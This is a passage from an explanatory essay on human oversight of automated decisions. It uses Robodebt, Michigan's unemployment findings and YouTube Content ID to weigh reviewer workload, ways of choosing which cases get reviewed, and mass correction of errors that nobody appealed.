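Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the best-known argument against relying on reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies make things worse because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools and let them blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. In the *Financial Times* in 2025 (listed in Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025), Green added that overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

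One reply is that agencies can design oversight better. Under the conditions set out in Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI, reviewers should know that they may override the system, and doing so shouldn't hurt their careers when managers count cases per hour. Their training should include cases the system is known to get wrong, and they should see its limits when they decide. The reviewers of default judgments show that good results are possible, at least on a task with clear requirements.

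Another reply is that taking people out hasn't gone well either. The Robodebt royal commission wanted automated systems designed "with human agency at its centre," as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt also raises a problem for Green's alternative, because approval in advance works only if the people approving can see the evidence. Ministers approved the scheme and the Ombudsman examined it, which is roughly the institutional scrutiny Green prefers, but it passed because officials withheld key information.

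Green is still right that requiring a reviewer doesn't show that review works. An operator can test whether it does by mixing old cases with known answers into the real ones and counting how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Estimating a catch rate of about 60 percent to within five points would take about 370 planted mistakes. A similar number of planted correct decisions would show how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. A court or regulator could ask for both rates before accepting that a person was in charge.

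Responsibility is harder to test. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinize it and what triggers action. In Robodebt, the important decisions were to use averaging and to keep using it after lawyers had raised doubts. A junior officer who approved a single debt could not have been accountable for either decision.

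### Ten minutes a case

At ten minutes a case and 1,800 working hours a year, one person can review 10,800 cases a year. Reviewing all 12.8 million Content ID disputes from 2025 would take about 1,200 people, which YouTube could afford. Reviewing all 2.5 billion claims would take about 232,000 people.

Companies can reduce the number of reviewers they need by giving each case less time. If YouTube assigned 50 people to the disputes, each dispute would get about 25 seconds. Robodebt's designers faced the same problem. According to Information Age, they wanted to start as many interventions in a week as the department usually made in a year, so keeping the old checks would have taken roughly 50 times the staff.

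Because people won't review every case, which cases they review matters more than whether they are involved at all. An operator can send a case to a human reviewer on request, when the software is unsure, when the stakes are high, or at random.

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 3,000 wrong. 2,000 of the mistakes are scattered among hard cases. The other 1,000 come from one fault, such as treating an exact match as proof of ownership, and the software assigns high confidence to all of them. The operator has staff to review 5,000 cases. Assume that one wronged person in ten objects, which was at best the rate in Michigan. Assume also that the 5,000 least confident decisions contain 60 percent of the scattered mistakes, and that reviewers always get the answer right.

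| Cases that reach a person | Mistakes found | Found from the shared fault | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 300 | 100 | People who stay silent |
| Least confident decisions | 1,200 | Almost none | Confident mistakes |
| Highest stakes | 150 | 50 | Small losses that add up |
| Random | 150 | 50 | Most individual mistakes |

When review happens on request, the person who objects often brings the missing fact, an advantage the table doesn't show. Michigan's agency said appeals often produced facts it hadn't seen before. The pianist would bring her contract, whereas a reviewer who picked her case from a list would have to write to her and ask for it.

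Choosing cases by confidence finds the most mistakes here only because of how the example is set up. This method requires a score that tracks the chance of error. *Beyond accuracy* tested one model on one labeling task, and it warns that the scores used to send cases to reviewers were not validated measures of confidence. Some systems also give no sign of uncertainty. Dividing a salary by 26 gives an exact answer every time, and a Content ID match on the pianist's own recording would be nearly perfect.

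If errors are equally common everywhere, choosing the highest-stakes cases for human review finds no more mistakes than choosing at random, but each mistake it finds matters more. A person should probably review a third copyright strike, an account suspension or the seizure of a tax refund before it takes effect. But which cases come first depends on who measures the stakes. A platform that measured them by advertising revenue would put a record label's video ahead of a shelter's fundraising appeal.

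Random selection is the only one of the four methods that estimates the overall error rate, to within about half a percentage point in the example, and it can find faults that nobody suspected. Although 97 percent of the reviews would only confirm a correct decision, the total work is small. The audit of 4,500 random Content ID claims described earlier would take 750 hours at ten minutes each, which is less than half a year's work for one person, or a year's work for a few people with the safeguards it needs.

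A sensible operator would combine these methods. It could have a person review every dispute, delay the most damaging decisions until a person has checked them, use confidence scores to choose what reviewers check in their remaining time, and review a random sample of decisions throughout. The random sample is the easiest to cut, because no individual user would notice.

### Correcting the cases nobody appealed

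In the example, reviewers who handle requests correct 100 of the 1,000 mistakes caused by the shared fault. The other 900 people have the same right to a correction but didn't ask for one. Recognizing the fault and searching for every decision it produced would reach them all at once, rather than slowly through more reviews.

People who don't respond may also be the ones who most need the correction. Community Legal Centres Australia says that some recipients of Robodebt letters couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Broe, the Michigan claimant, hadn't seen his notices. An agency that corrects only appealed cases leaves the debts with the people least able to fight them.

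Robodebt ended with a mass correction in which the government withdrew all the debts based on averaging, contested or not, and promised to refund A$751 million. Nobody had to prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight. The drawback is that this approach also forgives some genuine debts. According to the Federal Court's summary, about 13,000 people had paid more than they actually owed, which means they did owe something.

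Michigan decided each case again, which let it keep the findings it thought were right, but it didn't finish until August 2017, two years after it stopped using automated findings. The review still helped far more people than the lawsuit did. The Michigan courts limited the class action to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, according to State of Michigan (2022). The $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 people, and a court approved it in January 2024, Ford School (2024) reports.

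Compensation can take even longer than refunds. In June 2026 an Australian judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 Robodebt victims. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the money should arrive before the end of 2026, seven years after the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone.

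A platform can't always cancel every decision affected by an error, because that could harm another private party. YouTube releases every claim based on a faulty reference file, which is sound because the file was the only ground for those claims. It couldn't do the same if it found that its software had wrongly treated exact matches as proof of ownership. In the earlier example, 950 of every 1,000 such claims were valid. Releasing them all to help 50 musicians would put 950 infringing videos back online or take the income from those videos away from the rightful owners. YouTube would instead have to write to all 1,000 uploaders, set aside the advertising money while it waited, and ask the label about the ones who replied. Since many uploaders wouldn't answer, it should also look for evidence itself, such as contracts that the label has already sent it.

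The operator needs to keep its old files and record which rule produced each decision, and someone has to notice the fault. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them, and consider giving a body the power to audit them. It also recommended that officials stop collecting debts that people are disputing, unless the law expressly allows it. It called for a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and for the tribunal's important social security rulings to be published. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

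Terry Carney, an Australian law professor, doubts that the reforms are enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individual rights better than they deal with harm across a whole system. A stricter rule would require the operator to look for similar cases after a successful appeal. If three people won on the same ground, for instance, the operator would have to find and reopen every other case that depended on it, without being asked. Under that rule, the tribunal members who rejected income averaging would have stopped it years earlier, instead of canceling one person's debt at a time.
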